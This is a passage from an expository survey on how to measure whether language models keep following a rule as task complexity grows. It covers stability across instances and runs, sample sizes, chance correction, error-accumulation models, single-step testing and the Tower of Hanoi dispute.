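A milder version of this contrast appears in *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength* (2026), which tested whether five models could work out who a description built from personal relations refers to. A distilled DeepSeek model and o3-mini had almost the same average over four levels, 91.5% and 91.4%. The DeepSeek model stayed between 89% and 95%. O3-mini fell only slightly over the first three levels, from 94.4% to 93.1%, then dropped to 84.4% at the last.

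### Stability across instances

*Stability across instances* is how little accuracy changes between problems of equal complexity that differ only in surface details. To measure it, the tester runs each problem several times. If *pᵢ* is the share of runs in which the model solves problem *i*, and P is the accuracy for the whole level, then

spread = √(mean of (*pᵢ* − P)²)

The spread is 0 if the model does equally well on every problem. It reaches its maximum of 0.5 if the model always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half. A model that answers "yes" to everything has this maximum spread when half of the correct answers are "yes". Its accuracy is 50% at every level, so this failure is detectable only from the spread.

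In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of instability in a very easy problem. The model is told how many brothers and sisters Alice has and must say how many sisters her brother has. The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, because Alice is his sister too. The researchers wrote four versions with different numbers, none above seven, and ran each at least 30 times for every model and prompt style.

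GPT-4 solved one version almost every time and another almost never, under all three styles of prompt, so its average of 48% doesn't reflect its performance on either. Only GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus had higher averages, at 59% and 51%. Many weaker models were technically more stable than GPT-4 because they failed nearly every time on all four versions.

To find the cause, Nezhurina and colleagues kept the description of the family and changed the question. They asked how many siblings Alice has, how many brothers her sister has, or how many girls there are in total. The last question has the same answer as the original. Models that had failed the original did well on these controls, and most of the large swings in accuracy disappeared. The models could evidently read the numbers, follow the family relations and add. The researchers conclude that the models failed to recognise that problems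 with different numbers had the same structure.

A problem that needs only one addition gives a model little chance to make the small errors that accumulate in longer problems. A sweep can get some of the same protection by including several surface versions at its easiest level.

The study also shows that training on a problem can hide the instability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out a month after the Alice problem became public. It was almost perfect on the original and on a copy that replaced Alice with Bob, but it did badly on a newer version with both. When the researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of the original problem, its accuracy rose from near zero to near 100% on most versions of the original, but it still failed on the version with both Alice and Bob. Leaked test problems could therefore explain Claude's results, though the experiment cannot show that they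 did.

Reasoning models did better, but many also had large swings. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97% on a set of competition math problems but 59% on a version of the Alice problem about friends. O1-preview and o3-mini had only small swings. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers acknowledge that their problems lack variety.

Rewording a problem is another surface change. Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy*, introduced a method called SAGO that measures how much a model's behaviour changes when the wording does. They took 16 prompts from each of six datasets and altered the politeness, spacing, punctuation, capital letters, length or sentence form while keeping the meaning. For each prompt they calculated

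instability = √(mean of Δ²)

where Δ is the change in some property of the response after one rewording, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Squaring keeps positive and negative changes from cancelling out.

Which model is most stable depends on the property being measured. The first column of the table compares the wording of the responses, and the second compares their meaning. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the most stable wording, but GPT-5.4 had the most stable meaning.

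| Model | Instability of wording | Instability of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.414 | 0.056 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.312 | 0.105 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.505 | 0.120 |

SAGO compares each response with the model's response to the original prompt, not with the correct answer. A model that gave the same wrong answer to every wording would get a perfect score of 0. The method also keeps complexity fixed, so it can't show whether larger problems make a model more sensitive to wording.

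A tester can adapt the formula to a sweep by letting Δ be the change in the mark, from right to wrong or the reverse. The instability is then the square root of the share of rewordings that change the mark. If 4 out of 16 do so, the instability is 0.5. Plotting instability alongside accuracy at each level would show whether sensitivity to wording grows with size.

### Stability across runs

*Stability across runs* is how often the model gives the same verdict when it receives the same problem repeatedly. Language models normally choose each token partly at random, so the answers can differ. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), this variation persists even when testers fix the random seed or lower the *temperature*, the setting that controls randomness.

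If the model solves problem *i* with probability *pᵢ*, the chance that two runs get the same mark is

agreement = *pᵢ*² + (1 − *pᵢ*)²

The tester then averages agreement over the problems at a level. Agreement is 100% for a problem the model always or never solves, 82% for one it solves nine times in ten, and 50% for one it solves half the time. With few runs, it's better to count matching pairs of runs directly. If nine runs out of ten are right, 36 of the 45 pairs match, or 80%.

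This formula treats two different wrong answers as a match, so the tester should also save the answers themselves. A model that gives the same wrong sum ten times is probably following a faulty procedure, while ten different wrong sums suggest slips or guesses. On the versions of the Alice problem that were hard for models, the most common answer was wrong, so a majority vote over many runs would not have helped.

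Ni, Evkaya and de Carvalho (2026), in *One Run Is Not Enough*, gave GPT-4o 41 questions from university data-science courses, 100 times each. A response earned points for completing the task, for a correct result and for code that ran. The researchers measured instability as the standard deviation of a question's scores over the 100 attempts, rescaled to between 0 and 1. For questions on preparing data, instability was 0 at the easy level, 0.66 at the medium level and 0.81 at the hard level. For hard questions on supervised learning it was 1.00, meaning that complete success and complete failure were about equally common.

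Falling accuracy can by itself make a model look more erratic on harder problems. When an answer is either right or wrong, the standard deviation over runs is √(*pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)), which is largest at 50% accuracy and returns to 0 when the model always fails. If complexity is raised far enough, agreement between runs should therefore fall as the model approaches its breaking point and rise again beyond it. Ni and colleagues' three levels are also based on a judgment of difficulty rather than on one increasing quantity. They ran their models between March and June 2025 and do not claim that newer ones behave the same way.

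Instability across instances and across runs fit together in one equation. For right-or-wrong marks,

P(1 − P) = spread² + mean of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)

The left side depends only on the accuracy at the level, and the right side splits that value into differences between problems and randomness between runs. At 50% accuracy, the left side is 0.25. If a model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, all of the 0.25 comes from differences between problems. Its failures probably have something in common, which the tester should look for. If a model instead has an even chance on every problem, all of it comes from randomness between runs, and the model may be guessing or making random mistakes.

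The equation also helps with planning. Repeating a problem reduces only the uncertainty from randomness between runs, while adding a new problem also reduces the uncertainty from differences between problems. Suppose a tester can make 400 runs at a level where accuracy is 80% and the two sources contribute equally. With 400 different problems, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 2.0 percentage points. With 40 problems repeated ten times each, it is 4.7 points. Most of the runs should therefore go to problems run once, with the rest used to repeat a smaller subset.

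### How many problems each level needs

A perfect score on a small sample is weaker evidence than it looks. If a model's true accuracy is *p*, its chance of solving 25 problems out of 25 is *p*^25, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.89. So by the usual one-sided 95% standard, a score of 25 out of 25 is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 89%. For 200 out of 200, the same calculation gives 98.5%.

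The most common formula for error bars, P ± 1.96√(P(1 − P)/*n*) for *n* problems, breaks down here. For a perfect score it gives an error of zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against such formulas for tests with fewer than a few hundred problems. They rely on the central limit theorem, which describes averages over large samples. The paper recommends Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which has the endpoints

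[P + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(P(1 − P)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 25 out of 25, the interval runs from 87% to 100%. For 20 out of 25, it runs from 61% to 91%.

Small samples also make a steady model look unstable. A model with a true accuracy of 80% at each of five levels would typically show a range of about 19 points with 25 problems per level, and about 9 points with 100. Model A's range of 2 points would be typical only with about 2,000 problems per level.

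To plan a comparison between two levels, a tester can use the approximate formula

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true accuracies and *n* is the number of problems at each level. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a two-sided 5% test with 80% *power*, an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. Detecting a fall from 95% to 90% takes about 430 problems per level. A fall from 95% to 80% takes about 72, and one from 95% to 50% only about a dozen, although the formula is rough for so few. A sweep with 50 problems per level can therefore find a collapse but will usually miss the start of a gentle decline.

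### Correcting for chance

When a model can be right by guessing, raw accuracy exaggerates its ability. The standard correction is

adjusted accuracy = (P − *c*)/(1 − *c*)

where *c* is the accuracy of a blind guesser. On yes-or-no questions, 50% becomes 0, 75% becomes 50%, and 100% stays the same. A negative result means that the model does worse than guessing, which often points to a shortcut that favours the wrong answer.

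The correction matters most when the number of possible answers changes with complexity. If the easiest level offers two options and the hardest offers ten, the raw accuracy of a model that guesses at random falls from 50% to 10%, which looks like a model reaching its limits. The adjusted accuracy is 0 at both levels. For long sums, *c* is so close to zero that the correction makes no difference.

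The adjustment doesn't remove luck, however. A guesser gets at least 17 out of 25 yes-or-no questions right about 5% of the time, and 17 correct answers give an adjusted accuracy of 36%.

### Going past the first failures

A sweep that ends too early can make a limited model look stable. *Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* (2026) tested models on puzzles built from grids of increasingly long numbers. Going from 5 to 10 digits reduced accuracy by only 1 to 6%, but going to 20 digits reduced it by as much as 50%, a drop that a test ending at 10 digits would have missed.

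The first few failures don't show whether accuracy will keep sliding, drop to zero, or settle at a lower level, and these patterns suggest different causes. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) requires the tested range to cover the whole transition from almost certain success to rare success. Otherwise the breaking point is an extrapolation. Testing far beyond the transition adds little. Kutomanov cites a test with 10 to 160 rules in which five models almost never produced an answer without violations with 80 or more rules, so the upper half of the range was no use for comparing them. An adaptive procedure can save effort by choosing each new level of complexity based on the model's results so far.

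### When a smooth decline looks like a cliff

Even with complete data, a curve's shape depends on the scale used to plot it. The *odds* of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, and the *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds. An accuracy of 50% has log-odds of 0, 95% has 2.9, and 99% has 4.6.

*Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on chains of additions and subtractions, with eight attempts at each problem. The table shows the cases where the number of terms equals the number of digits in each term, with log-odds calculated from the published accuracies.

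| Terms and digits | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 93 | 87 | 75 | 56 | 41 | 27 | 14 | 7 |
| Log-odds | 2.6 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.2 | −0.4 | −1.0 | −1.8 | −2.6 |

Accuracy in percentages falls slowly at first, drops 19 points between five and six, and then falls more slowly again. Each step is a drop of about 0.6 to 0.9 in log-odds. A steady decline in log-odds is steepest in the middle when measured in percentages, so the 19-point drop is no evidence that the model changed its method at that point.

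The scoring method can make accuracy drop more sharply as a task gets more complex. Kutomanov asked GPT-4o mini to copy a text of random words while applying a list of rules, each replacing one word with another. The experiment covered 642,430 replacements, lists of 1 to 256 rules, and texts of up to 10,240 words. A statistical model separated the effect of the list's size from the effects of the text's length, the share of words to replace, and the positions of the word and the rule. Each doubling of the list lowered the log-odds of a correct replacement by about 0.43 (margin of error 0.10).

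The next table applies that figure to an imaginary model that starts at 99%. The last column assumes that each rule applies once, that errors are independent, and that an answer counts as correct only if every replacement is right.

| Rules in the list | Log-odds | Correct replacements (%) | Fully correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 99 | 99 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 98 | 97 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 98 | 91 |
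| 8 | 3.3 | 96 | 75 |
| 16 | 2.9 | 95 | 42 |
| 32 | 2.4 | 92 | 7 |
| 64 | 2.0 | 88 | 0 |

Between 4 and 32 rules, the accuracy of single replacements (the step accuracy) falls only from 98% to 92%, while accuracy on the whole task falls from 91% to 7%. Kutomanov cites a real case from Harada and colleagues, in which GPT-4o followed a single instruction 94% of the time when it stood alone and 85% of the time when it was one of ten. The share of answers that followed all their instructions fell from 94% to 21%.

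Kutomanov also combines the measured effects into an "instruction capacity", which for GPT-4o mini is about 37 or 38 rules at the 95% level. This capacity is an index of total load, because the formula adds up a penalty for every rule's position in the list, although any single replacement involves only one position. It therefore doesn't give the list length at which 95% of replacements are correct.

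A follow-up, *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (Kutomanov, 2026), reports capacities of 10 to 36 rules at the 50% level for seven models. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning had the lowest capacity, yet the number of rules hardly affected how well it carried them out in the tested range. This is another reason not to read the index as a breaking point.

The follow-up also found a serious problem with the original grading, which compared each line of the answer with the line of the same number in the correct text. Suppose a model copies the first four lines of a seven-line text, repeats lines 2 to 4 by mistake, and then finishes lines 5 to 7 correctly. The original grader would compare the repeated lines with lines 5 to 7 of the correct text and mark their replacements wrong. The new grader matches lines by content.

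With this change, at most 16% of GPT-4o mini's original failures were wrong replacements made while the model had kept its place in the text. The rest came from losing its place or from mismatched lines. When the model kept its place, it made about 95% of the replacements correctly. The size of the rule list had no detectable effect on how often the model lost its place. The original scores therefore measured copying as much as rule-following, and the only way to discover this was to inspect the wrong answers.

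## Separating accumulated small errors from loss of the rule

A model that follows the rule but occasionally slips will still fail most tasks that are long enough. So before attributing a collapse in accuracy to loss of the rule, a tester needs to know how much of the drop length alone would cause.

### The baseline: a constant chance of error

Let *p* be the *step accuracy*, the probability that the model carries out one step correctly. Suppose that *p* is the same at every step, that errors are independent, and that the model never corrects a mistake. The chance of getting two steps right is then *p* × *p*, and the chance of completing *n* steps is

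accuracy = *p*^*n*

The *horizon length* is the number of steps at which this chance falls to a chosen level *s*, usually 50%. Setting *p*^*n* = *s* and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(*p*) = ln(*s*), so

horizon length = ln(*s*)/ln(*p*)

At the 50% level, a step accuracy of 99% gives a horizon of 69 steps, 99.9% gives 693, and 99.99% gives about 6,930. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this relationship to argue that short benchmarks can hide progress. An increase from 99% to 99.9% looks trivial in a test of single steps, but it lets the model complete tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate.

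The effect looks larger in the Tower of Hanoi, where each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves. The table shows a solver that gets 99.9% of moves right at every tower size.

| Disks | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | 31 | 63 | 127 | 255 | 511 | 1,023 | 2,047 | 4,095 |
| Fully correct solutions (%) | 97 | 94 | 88 | 77 | 60 | 36 | 13 | 2 |

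The solver makes one slip per thousand moves at every size, but a graph of these results against the number of disks looks like a collapse, with high accuracy up to 8 disks and almost none at 12. The drop is steep because each extra disk doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the accuracy.

If the tester plots the logarithm of accuracy against the number of moves instead of the number of disks, constant accuracy per move gives a straight line. A line that bends downward means moves go wrong more often in longer solutions. Counting moves also makes comparisons between models fairer, because a model that makes a tenth as many errors per move can handle ten times as many moves but only about three more disks.

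The assumptions behind the baseline rarely hold exactly. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, calls independent errors a useful null model rather than a confirmed law. Correction can make a model much more reliable than the baseline predicts. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) give an invented example in which an agent has a 3% chance of error at each step, and each unrepaired error has a 5% chance per step of becoming fatal. Without repairs, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If the agent has a 25% chance per step of repairing an error, about 60% survive, even though only 5% of runs would contain no errors.

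Clustering also changes the result, because it leaves more runs free of errors than the same number of independent errors would. If 1% of steps go wrong independently, 37% of 100-step runs are free of errors. If the same number of errors all fall in one run out of twenty, 95% are. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found that agents' reliability fell faster with task length than independent errors would predict, and attributed this to positive correlation between errors. But clustering alone would make reliability fall more slowly, so the faster decline must have another cause, such as steps that get harder or a model that becomes less accurate as the run goes on.

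### When step accuracy falls during a run

Sinha and colleagues looked for such a decline in a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt lists common five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. A step counts as correct if the model updates its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong.

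Seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families did the task without being allowed to write out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had fewer than half its runs still free of mistakes by turn 15, so its average step accuracy was at most about 95.5%. The models were almost perfect at looking up numbers or adding two numbers when they had no total to carry. They had trouble doing both while keeping track of the total.

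Step accuracy also fell as the runs went on, which could be because the conversation was getting longer or because it contained more of the model's own mistakes. To separate the two explanations, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even after a fully correct history, so length alone reduced it somewhat. Adding more errors to the history lowered it further. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors *self-conditioning*, and suggest that a model trained to continue text tends to continue a pattern of mistakes too.

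Larger models were more accurate over long tasks but no less affected by planted errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but still got worse as the share of errors rose. With reasoning switched on, however, the Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers, which may explain why the errors had no effect.

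Self-conditioning is less useful for explaining a collapse in a complexity sweep. If one mistake makes an answer wrong, every run that is still correct has a history without mistakes, so the model has no errors to imitate. The share of fully correct runs depends only on the *hazard*, the chance of a first mistake at each step in a run that has had none so far. A general formula from Wang and colleagues, applied to first mistakes, gives

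accuracy after *n* steps = (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λ*ₙ*)

where λ*ₜ* is the hazard at step *t*. A constant hazard brings back *p*^*n*. A longer context can raise the hazard, but self-conditioning can do so only if the model makes mistakes that do not count, such as errors in its reasoning that it repairs before answering.

Self-conditioning matters more for agents that can recover from a mistake and still complete the task. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that in software engineering, 40.4% of steps that followed a wrong step were also wrong, compared with 3.0% of steps that followed a correct one. Difficult tasks could explain part of this gap, because they make errors more likely at both steps. The planted errors in the running-sum experiment avoid this problem.

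Sinha and colleagues also tested reasoning models by giving them many words at once and asking only for the final total. They searched for the longest list each model could add with at least 80% accuracy. The table shows the 2025 scores and the per-step error rate that would produce each score if step accuracy were constant.

| Model | Longest list | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 step in 9,750 |
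| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 step in 1,940 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 step in 1,720 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 step in 540 |

All four models would score above 99.8% on a test of single steps. Newer models still decline with length on some harder tasks. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for 3D worlds that play out in stages. On one of its tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 stages was about a fifth of its score on short sequences, although it declined less when run through the coding program Codex CLI. A world with more stages is also harder to design, so small errors may not be the only cause of the decline.

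Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, argue that the hazard itself grows with depth. They add a quadratic term to the error exponent, which gives a formula of the form

accuracy = e^−(*an* + *bn*²)

Slides for the paper show accuracy of 78% at 10 steps, 34% at 30 and less than 10% at 50. A constant step accuracy that gives 78% at 10 steps would give 47% at 30 and 29% at 50, both much higher than the reported results. Choosing *a* and *b* to match the results at 10 and 30 steps gives 9.5% at 50, which is consistent with the slides. Across twelve models, unaided accuracy fell below 50% at between 19 and 31 steps. Guo and colleagues see this as evidence of a limit in the models' architecture.

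*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tests a much longer task, in which gpt-oss-120b computes MD5, a standard function that turns a text into a 128-bit code. The model had to make 196 tool calls in order and carry four large numbers between them, while the tools did the arithmetic. With one provider, 21 of the 34 runs that produced a code produced the right one. This corresponds to a step accuracy of about 99.75%, so the result is compatible with *p*^*n* and a low error rate per step. The count leaves out 71 runs that produced no code, some of which were aborted development runs.

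Pai and Xian also found that success depended on whether the provider passed the model's earlier reasoning back to it at each turn. Without that reasoning, the model usually failed within the first 12 to 24 calls. A tester who didn't know about this setting could easily mistake the failure for a limit of the model.

### A formula for accumulated noise

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, explain the fall in accuracy through tiny errors inside the network. A transformer uses a mechanism called *attention* to decide how much weight to give each earlier token. At each step of a long sum, only a few digits matter, but a real model gives some weight to the rest. This adds noise that builds up with length. The theory makes four assumptions:

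1. For a given task and prompt, a small "effective model" can reproduce the language model's answers. It has the same structure as an ideal model that never errs, but slightly different parameters.
2. A token comes out wrong only when the internal error crosses a threshold. Below the threshold, the model still picks the right token, which wipes out the error.
3. The largest internal error in a run has *q* independent components, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero.
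4. The variance of these components grows in proportion to *c*^(2α), where *c* is the complexity parameter, such as the number of digits. Independent errors give α = ½. If the errors all push in the same direction, α = 1.

Together these assumptions give

accuracy = γ(*q*/2, *q*/(2*rc*^(2α))) / Γ(*q*/2)

Here γ(*s*, *x*) is the integral of *t*^(*s* − 1)e^(−*t*) from 0 to *x*, and Γ(*s*) is the same integral from 0 to infinity. Raju and Netrapalli set α to 1, which leaves two parameters to fit. The noise rate *r* measures the size of the errors relative to the threshold, and *q* is the number of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong.

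When *q* = 2, the formula reduces to 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²)). The table uses this version with *r* = 0.0001 and compares it with a constant step error chosen to give the same accuracy at *c* = 100.

| Complexity *c* | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated noise (%) | 98 | 63 | 22 | 6 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Constant step error (%) | 80 | 63 | 40 | 16 | 2.5 | 0.06 |

Accumulated noise has little effect on accuracy until it starts to cross the threshold, so accuracy stays high for longer and then falls more steeply. At very high complexity, accuracy falls more slowly than under a constant step error. For small *x*, the factor e^(−*t*) in the integral is close to 1, so γ(*q*/2, *x*) is approximately *x*^(*q*/2)/(*q*/2). Since *x* is proportional to *c*^(−2α), accuracy is approximately proportional to *c*^(−α*q*).

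The main text of the paper gives the exponent as −2α*q*, but its appendix agrees with −α*q*. With α = 1 and *q* = 2, an exponent of −α*q* means that doubling *c* should divide accuracy by four, as it does in the table when *c* goes from 400 to 800. The exponent in the main text would divide it by sixteen.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, with about 200,000 prompts in all. The eight tasks were:

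- reversing a list
- applying a chain of multiplications and additions
- choosing numbers from a list, with no two adjacent, to get the largest sum
- giving the first *c* moves of a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi
- adding decimal numbers
- adding decimal numbers with a prescribed algorithm
- adding binary numbers
- multiplying by a fixed four-digit number

The formula fitted well in almost every case, but Raju and Netrapalli report that a constant error rate per output token did not. In the Hanoi task, they gave the disks random labels to prevent recall of a memorised solution, and the prompt explained how to find each move. Accuracy still collapsed. The fitted values imply about a 60% chance of getting the first 34 moves right for DeepSeek-R1, the first 62 for Flash and the first 115 for Pro. Raju and Netrapalli take the good fit as evidence that small random errors caused the collapse, rather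 than the failure of reasoning that Shojaee and colleagues had suggested.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition did not fit the formula at all. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that Pro was using different methods for numbers of different lengths, which would violate the first assumption. They wrote a new prompt that avoided the word "addition" and told the model to split the numbers into digits, pair them up, add each pair and pass on the carries. With this prompt, Pro's accuracy followed the formula. An erratic curve may therefore mean that a model is switching methods, although this experiment did not identify which methods Pro had been using.

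They also tried to reduce the noise directly, using a new multiplication prompt that had Flash turn each number into a polynomial, which labels every digit with its place. The fitted noise rate fell from 0.022 to 0.0038, and accuracy began to fall steeply at about 16 digits instead of about 7. The prompt also changed the procedure, so clearer labels may not be the only reason for the gain.

### Why a good fit does not prove the rule

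A good fit shows that accumulated noise is enough to explain the curve, but not that the model was applying the right rule. The carry shortcut from the addition example produces nearly the same curve as a model that follows the rule but makes an error in one column out of 21. The baseline therefore fits the shortcut's curve well, even though the shortcut never applies the full rule.

The noise formula is even more flexible because it has two adjustable parameters. Average fits were equally good with α = ½ and α = 1, so we can't tell from the data whether the internal errors reinforce one another. Raju and Netrapalli chose α = 1 because it made *q* easier to interpret. But on the chain of multiplications and additions, *q* was 13.9 for Flash and 1.0 for Pro. For Pro on addition with the prescribed algorithm, it was only 0.56, which is hard to interpret because *q* is supposed to count directions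 of error.

A model that follows the rule throughout can still produce a poor fit, because its error rate may rise as its context grows or be much higher on a few steps. The tester needs data on individual steps to tell whether the cause is one of these or a missing rule.

### Testing single steps from correct states

A tester can measure step accuracy by giving the model correct intermediate states from every part of the task, each in a fresh prompt, and asking only for the next step. A model that has mastered the rule but makes occasional slips should do well from nearly all of these states, including those from puzzles it fails to solve in full. The product of the step accuracies predicts how often a complete solution will be correct. If the model's complete solutions are correct much less often than that, the cause is probably the long context rather than the steps themselves.

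Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, ran this test on the Tower of Hanoi and on the puzzle in which two groups of checkers swap places. The prompt explained an optimal strategy for each. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate never exceeded 8% at any step. On the checkers puzzle, it made almost no errors on most steps, but with 12 or more checkers on each side it failed more than half the time on a few particular steps. GPT-5.2 showed a similar pattern with 15 on each side, though the hard steps usually differed between models.

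When o4-mini got its hardest steps wrong, it typically left out one checker while copying a long row of identical ones, so the board came out too short. When Pushkin and Abbé tested choosing a move and updating the board separately, updating the board limited the model's performance. The model could evidently pick the right move on boards that it could not copy reliably. Its complete solutions still collapsed, and measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the reason.

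Single-step tests need large samples when errors are rare. Even 3,000 steps without an error show only, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 0.1%. A rate close to 0.1% could still produce the 36% accuracy on ten disks in the first table.

### Finding where the first errors occur

A faulty procedure tends to fail in the same places, unlike random slips, which can occur anywhere. To compare error rates across a task, the tester should divide the number of first errors in each stretch by the number of steps attempted there in runs that had no earlier error. Counting first errors alone is misleading because fewer and fewer runs remain free of errors. With a constant step accuracy of 99.9%, about 95 out of 1,000 runs make their first error in the first 100 steps, 86 in the next 100 and 78 in the 100 after that, even though the chance of an error at each step stays the same.

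In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) did this separately for several parts of one task. Qwen3-8B processed 400 records one at a time. It had to number each record, add two integers and say whether it had seen the record's code before. The record counter was never wrong in 8,000 steps. For recognising repeated codes, the hazard rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. A single pass-or-fail mark would have hidden this difference.

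The rise doesn't mean that the model forgot the rule for repeats. Codes could reappear after 150 or 300 records only later in the run, so the later steps included harder cases. For codes that reappeared after 5 or 40 records, the model did not miss more repeats in the second half than in the first. But it reported many more new codes as repeats in the second half.

Pai and Xian found a clearer sign of a systematic fault. MD5 has 64 rounds, and in seven failed runs the model jumped from round 39 to round 48. No successful run contained this jump. Random slips would be very unlikely to remove the same eight rounds so often. Pai and Xian suggest that the model cut short the second half of a 16-round block. In these runs, it no longer followed the prescribed sequence, even if it could still carry out any single round.

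Repeating a hard step and taking a majority vote can also separate the two kinds of error. Suppose a task has 195 steps and each has a 1% chance of error. The model completes 14% of tasks, and a vote among three attempts at each step raises this to about 94%. Now suppose the expected number of errors is the same, but they all fall on three steps, where the model gives the same wrong answer 65% of the time. The model completes 4% of tasks, and voting lowers this to 2% because the wrong answer usually wins.

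This is close to what happened with o4-mini on the checkers puzzle. Voting raised its success rate from 14% to 76% with 11 checkers on each side, but only from 0% to 16% with 12. With 13 on each side, it remained at 0%.

### Correcting an error and letting the model continue

A tester can also correct the model's state after an error and let it continue. A model that has only slipped should proceed normally from there, while one with a faulty procedure will probably make the same kind of mistake again.

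Serval introduced an error to see whether the model would recover. Partway through each of 20 runs, the program raised the counter in the model's latest answer by 10. The error persisted in all 20 runs, which is consistent with the model still counting, since adding 1 to a number that is 10 too high leaves it 10 too high. These answers were wrong when graded against the true count, but each followed correctly from the one before. When a reminder of the last correct count came before every later message, all 20 runs returned to the true count within two steps.

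Reports of a sweep should therefore state how they grade individual steps. Grading each answer against the true state can count one mistake hundreds of times, whereas checking whether each answer follows from the model's previous state counts it once.

Pushkin and Abbé tested a form of recovery without outside correction. Their method, LEAD, first prompts the model for the next step several times. If the answers differ, the model predicts eight steps ahead, starting from both the current state and the one before it. The program discards predictions that contradict steps it has already accepted, and keeps collecting votes until one answer leads by three votes. With 13 checkers on each side, o4-mini's success rate rose from 0% to 76%, although the method used about 15 times as many tokens as prompting for each step once.

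GPT-5.2's results on its hardest step in the 15-checker puzzle suggest why looking ahead helps. The model got the step right 50% of the time when it started immediately before that step, 74% when it started one step earlier, and every time when it started two or three steps earlier. Because the prompt had explained the strategy, these results are evidence that GPT-5.2 could apply the rule, but not that it could have found the rule by itself.

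## The Tower of Hanoi dispute: was the collapse in the model or in the test?

The best-known complexity sweep is *The Illusion of Thinking*, the puzzle study cited in the sections above, which predates most of these methods. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published it in June 2025 and concluded that reasoning models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities" for planning tasks. Critics replied that the test itself had caused the collapse in accuracy. They found real faults in the test, but most affect only puzzles larger than the ones where accuracy first collapsed.

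### Four puzzles and a sharp drop

The four puzzles were the Tower of Hanoi, the checkers puzzle, River Crossing and Blocks World. In this version of Blocks World, the blocks started in two stacks in alphabetical order, and the model had to interleave them in a single stack. For every puzzle, the model had to give a complete list of moves. A simulator checked that each move was legal and that the last one reached the goal. Each model made 25 attempts at each size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

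Shojaee and colleagues compared models with and without long reasoning: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. Given the same total number of tokens, the models without reasoning did as well or better on the smallest puzzles. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and every model scored zero on the largest ones.

Several other findings made the collapse look like more than a shortage of effort or knowledge:

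- **Shrinking reasoning:** The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, but only until about the point of collapse. After that they wrote less, even though they mostly had plenty of budget left. The drop was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude.
- **No gain from the algorithm:** Adding a step-by-step method for the Tower of Hanoi to the prompt didn't improve accuracy, and the collapse came at about the same size.
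- **Early errors:** With ten disks, which take 1,023 moves, the first wrong move typically came around move 100. Sometimes a larger tower went wrong sooner. One model failed before move 50 with 12 disks but got through more than 100 moves with ten.
- **Uneven performance across puzzles:** Claude was almost perfect on the five-disk tower, which takes 31 moves, but failed the three-pair River Crossing, which takes 11.

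They also extracted the candidate solutions from Claude's written reasoning. With up to four disks, Claude often found a correct solution early and then wrote wrong ones. With five to seven disks, later candidates were slightly more accurate than earlier ones. With eight or more disks, almost no candidates were correct.

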